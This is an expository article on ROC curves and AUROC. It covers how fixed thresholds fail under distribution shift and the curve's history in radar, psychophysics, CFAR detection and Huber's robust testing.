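# ROC analysis in classification and detection, and its limits as a measure of robustness

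## How an ROC curve is made and what it holds fixed

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph of how well a detector tells two kinds of case apart. The detector can be anything that gives each input a number and raises an alarm when the number is high enough, such as a radar receiver, a blood test, a spam filter or a program that monitors another program. The vertical axis shows how often the detector catches what it should, and the horizontal axis shows how often it raises a false alarm. Each point on the curve corresponds to one alarm threshold, from so high that the detector never raises an alarm to so low that it always does.

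The name comes from mid-century work on radar receivers, but the curve became widely used much later. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, found fewer than 50 papers a year on the subject up to 1990 and nearly 8,000 in 2017. They attribute this popularity to how easy the curve is to draw and read, and to its convenient mathematical properties. One of these is that the curve does not depend on the scale of the scores. This makes detectors easy to compare, but it also means that a detector can stop working at the threshold its users chose while its curve stays exactly the same.

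### Scores, thresholds and outcomes

Suppose a detector rates ten chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, and five of the patients have pneumonia. Those five are the positives, the cases the detector should catch, and the other five are the negatives. The detector gives each input a number, called its score, and a higher score means the input is more likely positive.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
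|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

To get from scores to decisions, someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.65, four patients raise an alarm, and the ten cases fall into a two-by-two table:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 3 true positives | 2 false negatives |
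| No pneumonia | 1 false positive | 4 true negatives |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that raise an alarm, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Doctors call it sensitivity, and people in other fields call it hit rate, recall or probability of detection. The false-positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate, is the share of negatives that raise an alarm, here 1 of 5, or 20%. Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is 1 − FPR, or 80% here.

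An operating point is the pair of FPR and TPR that a threshold gives on a particular population. On these ten patients, the threshold of 0.65 gives an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 60%, but it may well give a different operating point on the next ten.

Each rate uses only one row of the table, so the number of healthy patients doesn't affect the TPR and the number of ill patients doesn't affect the FPR.

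### Drawing the curve

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves through all its values. One can draw it by hand by starting with a threshold above every score and lowering it past one case at a time.

| Threshold | Cases that newly raise an alarm | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 | one positive | 0% | 20% |
| 0.85 | one positive | 0% | 40% |
| 0.75 | one negative | 20% | 40% |
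| 0.65 | one positive | 20% | 60% |
| 0.55 | one positive and one negative, tied at 0.60 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.45 | one negative | 60% | 80% |
| 0.35 | one positive | 60% | 100% |
| 0.20 | one negative | 80% | 100% |
| 0.05 | one negative | 100% | 100% |

Each positive moves the curve up by a fifth, and each negative moves it right by a fifth. The tied pair moves it in both directions at once, producing a slanted segment. The curve always starts at the bottom left corner, where no case raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where every case does. With thousands of cases, the steps become too small to see.

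Joining the points with straight lines is justified because, as Gneiting and Vogel explain, a user can obtain any point on the line between two thresholds by choosing at random between them. A clinic that tosses a fair coin for each patient to choose between the thresholds 0.65 and 0.55 will on average have an FPR of 30% and a TPR of 70%, halfway along the slanted segment.

If every positive case scores above every negative case, the curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top. If the scores are unrelated to whether a patient has pneumonia, any threshold flags about the same share of patients with pneumonia as without it, and the curve lies near the diagonal.

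### The area under the curve

People often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AUROC), which is 0.78 for the ten X-rays. This area equals the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The five positives and five negatives form 25 pairs. The positive has the higher score in 19 of them and ties in one, which gives 19.5 out of 25, or 0.78.

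So the AUROC is a probability: the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, ties counted as half. If X₁ is the score of a random positive and X₀ the score of a random negative, the definition in *FROC* (2024), a paper on fair classifiers, amounts to

AUROC = P(X₁ > X₀) + ½ P(X₁ = X₀).

The half comes from breaking ties at random, according to *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), which also notes that the estimate becomes 0/0 if the test set contains only one class.

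Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, sketches a proof that the area under an ROC curve equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. The proof cuts the area into thin horizontal strips. In the X-ray example there are five strips, one for each positive, and each is 0.2 high. The width of a strip is the share of negatives that score below that positive. It is 1 for the patients at 0.95 and 0.90, 0.8 for the patient at 0.70, and 0.4 for the patient at 0.40. The patient at 0.60 scores above three negatives and ties with a fourth, so that strip has an average width of 0.7. The widths add up to 3.9, so the area is 3.9 × 0.2, or 0.78. This sum is also the average, over all positives, of the chance of scoring above a random negative, with a tie counted as half.

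The AUROC is 0.5 when the two classes have identical score distributions and 1 when every positive scores higher than every negative. A value below 0.5 means that the scores tend to rank negatives above positives. Howard (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, points out that a perfect detector with its output inverted has an AUROC of 0. Gneiting and Vogel propose calling values from 0.75 to 0.85 "substantial" and values from 0.85 to 0.95 "strong", though these labels describe only the ranking.

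An AUROC does not determine any operating point, and an operating point does not determine the AUROC. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, works out how loose the connection is. If all one knows is a single operating point, the AUROC can lie anywhere between

sensitivity × specificity and sensitivity + specificity − sensitivity × specificity.

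At the threshold 0.65, the X-ray detector has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8. Given only that point, the area under its ROC curve could be anywhere from 0.48, which is worse than guessing, to 0.92.

### Two distributions, and nothing else

The curve depends on two things: how the scores spread out among the positives, and how they spread out among the negatives. These are the class-conditional distributions of the score. (The term also applies to the inputs themselves: the X-rays of ill patients follow one class-conditional distribution, those of healthy patients another.) Write F₁(t) for the share of positives that score at or below t, and F₀(t) for the share of negatives that do. Then

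TPR(t) = 1 − F₁(t) and FPR(t) = 1 − F₀(t).

When the scores are continuous, one can eliminate the threshold t and write the curve directly:

TPR = 1 − F₁(F₀⁻¹(1 − FPR)).

The formula converts an acceptable FPR into the threshold that produces it among the negatives, then gives the proportion of positives above that threshold. Sameni uses the formula to show that the two distributions also determine the AUROC.

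Prevalence, the share of positives among all cases, does not appear in the formula. In the X-ray example it is 50%. Adding 45 healthy patients, nine at each of the five scores that healthy patients already had, lowers it to 9%. At the threshold 0.65, false alarms go from one among five negatives to ten among 50, so the FPR is still 20%. The rest of the curve doesn't change either. But the share of alarms that are right at that threshold falls from 3 in 4 to 3 in 13. Machine learning researchers later disputed whether a measure that ignores this is suitable for rare events.

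The scale of the scores does not affect the curve either. Squaring all ten scores turns 0.95 into about 0.90, 0.80 into 0.64 and 0.10 into 0.01. The patients stay in the same order, so lowering a threshold past them produces the same steps and the same curve. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) states the general proposition that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged.

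However, a user who keeps the threshold at 0.65 after squaring the scores will get alarms for two patients instead of four. The TPR falls from 60% to 40% and the FPR from 20% to zero. To keep the old operating point, the user would have to square the threshold too.

One curve therefore fits many different pairs of score distributions. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve determines the full joint distribution of scores and outcomes when combined with both the prevalence and the overall distribution of scores, but not with only one of them. Someone who has the plot but not the scores cannot tell at what score the positives begin, which they need to know to set a threshold.

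### A Gaussian example

The consequences are easier to see with smooth distributions. Suppose the negatives' scores follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the positives' scores follow N(2, 1). The user can tolerate false alarms on 1% of negatives and so sets the threshold at 2.326, the value that 1% of negatives score above. Thirty-seven percent of positives score above it.

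For two normal distributions with means μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, Sameni gives the AUROC as

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Here that is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. It counts as "strong" on Gneiting and Vogel's scale, even though the detector misses almost two thirds of the positives at the setting in use. There is no contradiction. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, and most of them allow far more false alarms than 1%.

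Then the detector goes into use, the threshold stays at 2.326, and the scores move.

| | Negatives | Positives | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | N(0, 1) | N(2, 1) | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Both classes up by 1 | N(1, 1) | N(3, 1) | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |
| Both classes down by 1 | N(−1, 1) | N(1, 1) | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |
| Only the positives down by 1 | N(0, 1) | N(1, 1) | 1% | 9% | 0.76 |

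In the first case, both classes move upward, perhaps because a new scanner makes every image look slightly more like pneumonia. The distance between the classes is still 2, so the formula gives the same AUROC, and the whole curve is also unchanged. But about 920 of every 10,000 healthy patients now raise an alarm, where the user had planned for 100. More of the ill patients raise one too, but a clinic with staff for only 100 follow-up examinations can't examine everyone flagged.

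Landy describes signal detection theory, the psychological theory built around this Gaussian model, as a way to separate discriminability, which determines the detector's curve, from the criterion (the threshold), which determines where on that curve it operates. He also notes that one can shift or stretch the whole score axis without changing any of the rates. That holds if the criterion moves with the axis. Here the axis has shifted but the threshold has not, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 2.326 to 1.326 on the original population. The detector's curve is unchanged, but it no longer operates at the point that was chosen.

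When the scores of both classes shift down, the operating point slides the other way along the curve. The TPR drops from 37% to 9%, so the detector misses about ten positives for each one it catches. This change is harder to notice from the outside than an upward shift because false alarms almost disappear, falling to about 4 in 10,000. A team that tracks only complaints about false alarms would conclude that the detector had improved.

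If only the positives move down, as might happen with a milder form of the disease, the FPR stays at the intended 1%. The TPR falls to 9%, just as it did when both classes moved down, so counting caught and missed patients would not distinguish the two situations. The AUROC would, because it has fallen to 0.76. If both classes have moved down by 1, the user can restore the original FPR of 1% and TPR of 37% by lowering the threshold by 1. If only the positives have moved, lowering the threshold to 1.326 brings the TPR back to 37% but raises the FPR to 9.2%, and no threshold restores both original rates because that pair is no longer on the curve.

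The loss of order is a ranking failure, because positives no longer score above negatives as reliably as they did, and the AUROC falls. Ranking failures vary in degree, and an AUROC of 0.76 is still much better than chance. In an operating-point failure, the ranking is still good, but the threshold in use gives a bad TPR or FPR. Shifting both classes together causes this second kind of failure: an upward shift raises the FPR, and a downward shift lowers the TPR.

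Two more terms help describe the second kind of failure. The realised FPR is the FPR measured in use, rather than the one the threshold was set to give. After the upward move, it is 9.2% against an intended 1%. Threshold transfer is the question of whether a threshold set on one population keeps its intended FPR on another. Measuring AUROC again on the new population does not answer this question. In *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) criticise the common machine learning practice of reporting a good AUROC on a validation set and another on a test set, when the scores themselves may have drifted between the two. They point out that in real use somebody has to fix the threshold in advance.

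The second AUROC would at least reveal a ranking failure, but the first reveals neither kind of failure. In all three scenarios, the original curve still correctly describes the original test, N(0, 1) against N(2, 1), with an AUROC of 0.92. It contains no information about N(1, 1) against N(3, 1) or any other pair, because an ROC curve describes one pair of class-conditional distributions. Inferring anything from it about a second pair requires a reason from outside the curve to think the two pairs are alike.

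### Ways in which populations differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the population a detector was tested on and the one it is used on. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, also calls it "dataset shift" and observes that nobody can make meaningful predictions for a new, unlabeled population without assumptions about the nature of the shift. Two assumptions are especially popular, and they have opposite implications for ROC curves.

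Label shift is a change in prevalence that leaves both class-conditional distributions unchanged. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more people are ill but the illness looks the same on an X-ray. They prove that a fixed detector's outputs keep the same distribution within each class. The ROC curve and the operating point therefore stay the same. If pneumonia prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, the Gaussian detector's FPR stays at 1% and its TPR at 37%, but the share of alarms that are correct rises from about 4% to about 66%.

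Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of a positive given the input stays the same. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from age alone. It will rank patients fairly well in a town where they range from 20 to 90, but little better than chance in a clinic where they are all between 60 and 65, even though the risk at each age is the same in both places. The model's predictions at each age are no less correct in the clinic, but the ill and the healthy are closer in age there, so their score distributions overlap more and the AUROC is lower.

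van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, connects the two kinds of shift with two medical tasks. Diagnosis works backwards from symptoms to the disease that caused them, so between a family doctor and a hospital one might expect mainly the frequency of the disease to change. Prognosis works forwards, from present characteristics to a later outcome, and there one might expect the characteristics to change. In his simulations the AUROC stayed the same across settings for the diagnostic model and varied for the prognostic one. He also compared published cardiovascular models with later tests of the same models, and found that the AUROC of prognostic models did vary more. The comparison is lopsided, though: of 1,170 later tests, only 16 concerned diagnostic models.

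The assumption that a disease looks the same everywhere often fails, because "ill" covers a range of conditions. Case mix is the blend of easy and hard cases within each class. (Van Amsterdam uses the term more broadly, counting any change in how often the causes occur, which in diagnosis includes a change in prevalence alone.) Suppose the negatives are again N(0, 1) and the threshold is 2.326, but the positives are a mix of severe cases with scores from N(3, 1) and mild cases with scores from N(1, 1). With equal numbers of each, the AUROC is 0.87 and the TPR is 42%. With nine mild cases for every severe one, the AUROC is 0.78 and the TPR is 16%, although the FPR and the score distribution for each kind of patient are unchanged.

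Prevalence and case mix can also change together. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) considers a disease whose prevalence changes by different amounts in different age groups, while its symptoms at any given age stay the same. The ages of the ill then change along with their number, though a hospital's records might show only a rise in cases. If the disease is harder to see on an X-ray at some ages than at others, the positives' scores shift and the old curve no longer applies.

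## Radar and perception experiments, 1947 to 1985

The ROC curve comes from the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, which worked on signal detection in the early 1950s. Wesley Peterson, Ted Birdsall and W. C. Fox introduced it in technical reports in 1953 and published a full account in *The theory of signal detectability* (1954). They imagined an observer who receives a varying voltage for a set time and has to decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. They wanted to know what method the observer should use and what kind of receiver would carry it out, and they used the ROC curve to show how well such a receiver performs.

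### The wartime claim

Many accounts place the origin of the curve about a decade earlier. The blog post *The history of the ROC curve* (Huijzer.xyz, 2024) starts with Wikipedia's version, in which radar engineers developed the curve from 1941 onwards to detect enemy objects, and checks the story against early publications.

The physicists Lawson and Uhlenbeck wrote *Threshold Signals* (1950) to describe, as completely as they could, the wartime research on weak signals at MIT's Radiation Laboratory, so it is a good place to look for wartime ROC curves. The performance curve in its chapter on detectability, which they call a betting curve, plots the observer's success rate against signal strength. Nothing in the chapter plots detections against false alarms. To measure a betting curve, experimenters showed a radar echo at one of six positions on an oscilloscope screen, moved it at random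 every few seconds, and asked an observer to guess where it was. They repeated this at different signal strengths and discounted the successes that chance alone would produce. By convention, the smallest detectable signal was the one that the observer got right 90% of the time. An echo was always present, so the observer could point to the wrong place but could not raise a false alarm.

That does not rule out ROC curves elsewhere, because Lawson and Uhlenbeck admit that they lacked convenient access to much of the work at other institutions. But the other early candidates do not qualify either. *A statistical theory of target detection by pulsed radar* (Marcum, 1960), a reprint of a 1947 report for the RAND Corporation, gives the probability of detecting a target at each range, where engineers had usually quoted a single maximum range. It also accounts for the average time between false alarms.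 So Marcum had both quantities that an ROC curve needs, but according to Huijzer.xyz none of his graphs plots one against the other.

The British radar theorist P. M. Woodward plotted the two error probabilities against each other in a 1953 book. Huijzer.xyz describes his "LF error diagram", in which F is the probability of a false alarm and L the probability of missing a signal. Since the TPR is 1 − L, the diagram is an ROC curve upside down. Woodward wrote that the right balance between the two errors might depend on how likely a signal is and on what kind of disaster each mistake would cause. The first Michigan reports came out the same year, and in one of them Fox proposed the name "receiver operating characteristic".

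Radar operators during the war had little use for an ROC curve because they did not apply a numerical threshold that it could have helped them set. At Chain Home, Britain's early-warning network, they watched the raw trace on a screen and judged whether a flicker was an aircraft. Experienced operators could follow echoes weaker than the surrounding noise, apparently by recognising patterns over time.

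The published record therefore supports a weaker claim than the popular one. Wartime radar research supplied the problem and some of the mathematics, but the curve itself appeared in print about eight years after the war. A retired engineering professor cited by the blogger believes the concept dates from the war. An unpublished wartime graph may exist, but nobody in this debate has produced one.

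### The likelihood-ratio receiver

The mathematics that carried over from the war concerned the best possible observer. Suppose one knows how often each input occurs when there is only noise, f₀(x), and how often it occurs when there is also a signal, f₁(x). The likelihood ratio of the input x is

L(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x).

An input's likelihood ratio is 6 if the input occurs six times as often with a signal as without one. Peterson and colleagues concluded that the best receiver outputs this ratio. An observer who must answer yes or no then chooses a threshold on the ratio, called the "operating level", and answers yes when the output exceeds it.

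A stronger input isn't always better evidence of a signal. Suppose the signal can push a voltage either up or down, so that the readings occur with these probabilities:

| Voltage | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 5% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Signal and noise | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 6 |

If the user can tolerate an FPR of 10%, the likelihood-ratio receiver raises an alarm at −2 and at 2, and its TPR is 60%. A receiver that uses the voltage itself as its score would raise an alarm at 2 and, to reach the same FPR, at a randomly chosen quarter of the readings of 1. Its TPR is only about 34%.

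The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, states that among all rules with a given FPR, the one that raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio L(x) is above a threshold has the highest TPR. The proof rests on the fact that raising an alarm at input x adds f₀(x) to the false alarms and f₁(x) to the detections, so L(x) = f₁(x)/f₀(x) measures the detections gained per false alarm. A rule therefore gets the most detections within a fixed FPR by including the inputs with the highest L(x) first and continuing in descending order until it reaches that FPR. Each further step along the resulting ROC curve adds fewer detections per false alarm, so the curve gets flatter from left to right. Its slope at any point equals the likelihood-ratio threshold there.

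Before 1954 there were several competing definitions of the best observer. *Threshold Signals* used the "ideal observer", a concept initiated by A. J. F. Siegert, who makes the fewest total errors. If a signal is present in half of the trials and the observer gets several independent readings in each, the ideal observer multiplies their likelihood ratios and answers yes when the product exceeds 1. Lawson and Uhlenbeck remarked in a footnote that this theory was practically identical to Neyman and Pearson's. Woodward and Davies defined the best observer as one who calculates the probability that a signal is present. Peterson and colleagues showed that all these definitions require the same receiver. For example, the odds that a signal is present are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before the reading, so ranking inputs by these odds gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood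 ratio.

What differs is the threshold. The ideal observer's threshold of 1 corresponds to a single point on the curve, and it suits a user for whom signals are as common as their absence and both errors are equally bad. The Michigan authors left the choice to the user, who should consider the permissible false-alarm rate, the prior probability of a signal and the relative importance of the two errors. To minimise expected cost, the threshold should be

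t = (P(no signal) / P(signal)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If one reading in 1,000 contains a signal and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the optimal likelihood-ratio threshold is 999/100, or about 10.

"Best" here means best for the f₀ and f₁ used in the ratio. Peterson and colleagues assumed Gaussian noise with constant power and a flat spectrum over a limited frequency band, and derived the receiver for seven special cases. *Statistical theory of signal detection* (Middleton, 1954) also treated detection as a test of statistical hypotheses. It allowed noise with any statistical properties, but the engineer still had to know what they were.

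### One curve for each signal power

Peterson and colleagues pointed out that changing the signal power changes the detection problem, so a receiver has a family of ROC curves rather than just one.

The simplest case is a signal whose exact form the receiver knows. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio then has a normal distribution both with and without the signal. The two distributions have the same spread, and the distance between their means, in standard deviations, grows as the square root of the signal power. If the weakest signal below gives a distance of 1, the family looks like this:

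| Relative signal power | Distance between means | TPR at an FPR of 1% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2 | 37% | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 75% | 0.98 |

The receiver and the noise are the same in all three rows. The receiver's AUROC is defined only for a given signal power. As an aircraft flies away from the radar, its echo weakens, and the receiver's performance shifts from one ROC curve to another even if the threshold stays the same.

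The TPR column, read from top to bottom, is roughly the wartime betting curve, which shows how success depends on signal strength. Peterson and colleagues noted that betting curves are easy to obtain from a family of ROC curves. ROC curves can't be recovered from a betting curve, because a betting curve holds the observer's way of answering fixed and so contains no information about other thresholds.

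Besides signal power, a curve holds fixed how uncertain the receiver is about the signal, for example about its starting time or frequency. In two of the seven cases, the Michigan group also varied this uncertainty and worked out how detection depends on it.

### Sensitivity and willingness to say yes

Two other researchers at Michigan, Wilson Tanner and John Swets, applied the theory to people. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Tanner took the group's ideas about ideal detectors into psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Since Gustav Fechner in 1860, psychophysicists had measured sensitivity by how often people correctly reported a faint stimulus, but a person who says yes on every trial gets a perfect score on this measure.

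Researchers knew this and tried to correct for it. The usual correction assumed that a stimulus either crosses a sensory threshold, in which case the person notices it, or has no effect at all. (This threshold is a property of the senses, unlike the adjustable threshold of a detector.) A false alarm is then a pure guess. If a share p of the signals cross the sensory threshold, and the person guesses yes on a share g of all the other trials, then

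TPR = p + (1 − p)g and FPR = g.

Solving for p gives the corrected score, (TPR − FPR) / (1 − FPR). This theory predicts that the ROC curve traced as g varies is a straight line from (0, p) to (1, 1).

Tanner and Swets proposed instead that noise is always present in the nervous system, that a stimulus adds to it, and that a person says yes when the total exceeds a criterion. The criterion can shift with expectations and rewards, so someone who expects many signals, or who earns more for a detection than they lose for a false alarm, will accept weaker evidence. The theory therefore predicts a curved ROC, like those engineers had drawn for receivers.

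An example shows how much the choice between the theories matters. Suppose a light raises the average internal response by one standard deviation, and the same person takes the test twice, first with a strict criterion of 1.5 and then with a lenient one of 0.5.

| | TPR | FPR | Corrected for guessing | Distance between means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 31% | 7% | 26% | 1 |
| Lenient | 69% | 31% | 55% | 1 |

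Judged by hits alone, the person seems to have become more than twice as sensitive, and the correction for guessing doesn't remove this false impression. The distance in the last column stays at 1 because the person's eyesight has not changed, only their willingness to say yes. Psychologists call this distance d′ ("d prime") and estimate it as Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies.

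Tanner and Swets tested the theory with faint lights. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954) analysed how observers detect a light against a uniformly lit background. Their companion paper for engineers, *The human use of information* (1954), reported two experiments in which the observers knew exactly what signal to expect. The proportion of correct detections depended on the proportion of false alarms, and the observers tended towards the behaviour that would maximise their expected gain. They concluded that psychologists needed to re-evaluate the idea of a sensory threshold.

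Tanner and Swets also compared two kinds of test. In a yes-no test, the observer reports whether there was a light. In a forced-choice test, the observer knows that there was one and reports when or where it appeared, so willingness to say yes does not affect the result. With two alternatives, the theory predicts that the observer picks the right one whenever the signal produces the larger response. The share of correct answers should therefore equal the AUROC, which is 0.76 for a d′ of 1. Tanner and Swets derived predictions for both tests from a single model and reported that the results were consistent with each other. This supports the model more strongly than a good fit to yes-no data alone, since a wrong account of how the criterion works would have made the two estimates of sensitivity disagree.

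Swets later applied this separation of sensitivity from criterion to medical diagnosis. The separation had worked well in the laboratory partly because the experimenters controlled the light and the background. With both held constant, an observer who changed the criterion only moved along one curve. With an outdoor radar set, by contrast, the threshold stays where engineers set it while the background changes.

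### When the noise doubles

Marcum's calculations assumed random noise at the receiver input and left out clutter, the unwanted echoes from things such as rain, waves and hills. His colleague Peter Swerling added targets whose echoes vary in strength, as an aircraft's do when it turns. *Probability of Detection for Fluctuating Targets* (Swerling, 1954) gave detection probabilities for several kinds of fluctuation. *Detection of Fluctuating Pulsed Signals in the Presence of Noise* (Swerling, 1957) extended the theory to echoes whose strength changes gradually from pulse to pulse.

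In the usual design procedure he described, an engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm probability, calculates the threshold that produces it when only noise is present, and then calculates the probability of detection. His formulas simplify the mathematics by expressing the receiver's output as a multiple of the noise power, but an engineer has to know the noise power to use such a threshold on real equipment.

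The simplest version of the model, with a single pulse, shows what happens when that knowledge is out of date. The power of the noise at the output has an exponential distribution with mean ν, so the chance that it exceeds a threshold T is

FPR = e^(−T/ν).

In a common model of a fluctuating target, the echo and the noise together also have an exponential distribution, with mean ν(1 + S), where S is the ratio of average signal power to average noise power. So

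TPR = e^(−T/(ν(1 + S))).

The exponent is the one for the FPR divided by 1 + S, which gives the ROC curve directly:

TPR = FPR^(1/(1 + S)).

The area under it is (1 + S)/(2 + S).

A radar with S = 15 and an intended FPR of one in a million has a threshold of 13.8 times the noise power, a TPR of 42% and an AUROC of 0.94. If it checks a million combinations of distance and direction every minute, it will raise one false alarm a minute on average until the noise doubles.

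| | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 1 in 1,000,000 | 42% | 0.94 |
| Noise doubles, threshold stays | 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 0.89 |
| Noise doubles, threshold doubles too | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.89 |
| Noise and signal both double, threshold stays | 1 in 1,000 | 65% | 0.94 |

At the old threshold, the operator now gets 1,000 false alarms a minute. The TPR has gone up slightly, because the extra noise pushes some weak echoes over the threshold. Anyone who checked the radar by flying known aircraft past it would find nothing wrong.

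The AUROC falls only from 0.94 to 0.89, which still counts as "strong" on the scale that Gneiting and Vogel proposed. FPRs of one in a million and one in a thousand both lie in the leftmost thousandth of the graph, where changes can alter the total area by at most 0.001. Almost all of the 0.05 drop therefore comes from FPRs that are too high for operating a radar.

The detector has failed in two ways. The signal-to-noise ratio S has halved to 7.5, which is a mild ranking failure, because even after the engineers double the threshold to bring the FPR back to one in a million, the TPR is 20% instead of 42%. The thousandfold increase in false alarms is an operating-point failure, which occurs alone in the last row of the table. There, an amplifier drifts and doubles both the signal and the noise, so S is still 15, but the realised FPR is again one in a thousand.

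### A threshold that follows the noise

Engineers had long tried to limit the effects of strong backgrounds. Lawson and Uhlenbeck's book, for example, describes automatic gain controls that stop clutter from saturating the receiver. In 1968, H. M. Finn and R. S. Johnson analysed a more precise method, called cell-averaging constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection, in which the radar measures the background around each point it checks and sets the threshold accordingly.

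A radar divides the range of distances into cells. To test a cell, the cell-averaging detector adds up the power in M neighbouring reference cells to get a total Z, and raises an alarm if the power in the test cell exceeds aZ, where a is a fixed multiplier. The designer must choose a to give the intended FPR without knowing the noise power ν.

If Z were known, the chance that noise in the test cell exceeds aZ would be e^(−aZ/ν), as before. Z is the sum of M independent powers, so this expression is a product of M factors, one for each reference cell, and the FPR is the product of their averages. For one cell with exponential noise of mean ν, the average is

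∫ (1/ν) e^(−x/ν) e^(−ax/ν) dx = 1/(1 + a),

with x running from 0 to infinity. The noise power has cancelled out. Multiplying the M factors gives

FPR = (1 + a)^(−M), and therefore a = FPR^(−1/M) − 1.

The threshold now transfers between noise levels. If the noise doubles, Z doubles on average too, and the FPR remains one in a million. The same calculation for a cell that contains a target gives

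TPR = (1 + a/(1 + S))^(−M).

The price is a lower TPR, because a handful of cells gives only a rough estimate of the noise. If the estimate happens to be too low, a false alarm becomes much more likely, so the multiplier has to include a safety margin. For the same radar, with S = 15 and an FPR of one in a million, the margin looks like this:

| Reference cells | Threshold, as a multiple of the average reference power | TPR |
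|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.0 | 13% |
| 16 | 21.9 | 27% |
| 32 | 17.3 | 35% |
| 64 | 15.4 | 38% |
| Noise power known exactly | 13.8 | 42% |

With 16 reference cells, the echo would have to be about 58% stronger to bring the TPR back to 42%. CFAR detection also does not fix the ranking failure. When the noise doubles, the detector with 16 cells keeps its FPR, but its TPR drops from 27% to 9%.

More reference cells give a better estimate, but they reach further from the test cell, where the background may be different. The derivation assumed equal average noise power in all the cells, which is false at the edge of a clutter region, such as the front of a rainstorm. Suppose the background is ten times as strong inside the storm as outside, and eight of the 16 reference cells lie on each side of the edge.

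If the test cell is just inside the storm, half of its reference cells are too quiet and the threshold is too low. Each quiet cell contributes a factor of 1/(1 + a/10) instead of 1/(1 + a) to the FPR. The FPR, which is meant to be constant, rises from one in a million to about 360 in a million, and this can produce a line of false alarms along the storm's inner edge. If the test cell is just outside, the storm raises the threshold, and the TPR for the same aircraft falls from 27% to about 0.4%.

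A second aircraft can also interfere with detection. If its average echo is equally strong and it occupies a single reference cell, the first aircraft's TPR falls from 27% to 12%, because the detector counts part of the second echo as background. Later designs dealt with some of these cases. One averages the cells on each side of the test cell separately and uses the larger average, which reduces false alarms at a clutter edge but makes it easier for one aircraft to hide another. Choosing between such designs requires some idea of which kinds of uneven background the radar will encounter.

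### Huber's worst-case test

CFAR detection corrects for the noise level but assumes that the shape of the noise distribution stays the same. Real noise often contains bursts that no Gaussian or exponential model would predict. In *Detection in Non-Gaussian Background*, Rudnick (1958), of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, wrote that someone designing a detector for such noise is unlikely to know even its basic statistics and will also wonder whether they are stable enough to rely on.

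Rudnick's remedy was to reject readings above a limit before averaging the rest. This discards some of the signal, but it helps the detector overall if the bursts cause most of the fluctuation in the average. He compared several versions by how far a signal raised the output relative to the output's usual fluctuation. Leaving the rejected readings out of the average generally worked better than counting them as zeros. He also considered clipping, which replaces every reading above the limit with the limit itself. A designer could use his formulas to estimate the benefit from recordings of the noise, without detection experiments, but could not use them to determine the best treatment when the noise was partly unknown.

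In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber found a test with a guarantee for that situation, provided the assumed distributions are nearly right. When only noise is present, a share 1 − ε of the readings follows the model f₀, and the remaining share ε, which might be 1%, can follow any distribution. The same holds for readings with a signal and the model f₁. Statisticians call these contaminated distributions.

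Each model now stands for a set of possible distributions. Huber looked for the pair, one from each set, that is hardest to tell apart. An opponent trying to make noise look like a signal would put the contamination where the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀ is very high, because a few noise readings there do the most damage. One trying to hide signals would put it where the ratio is very low. If both place their contamination as effectively as possible, the likelihood ratio for the resulting pair is the original ratio clipped at an upper and a lower limit. The best test for this pair therefore multiplies the clipped ratios, and the contaminated share ε determines the limits.

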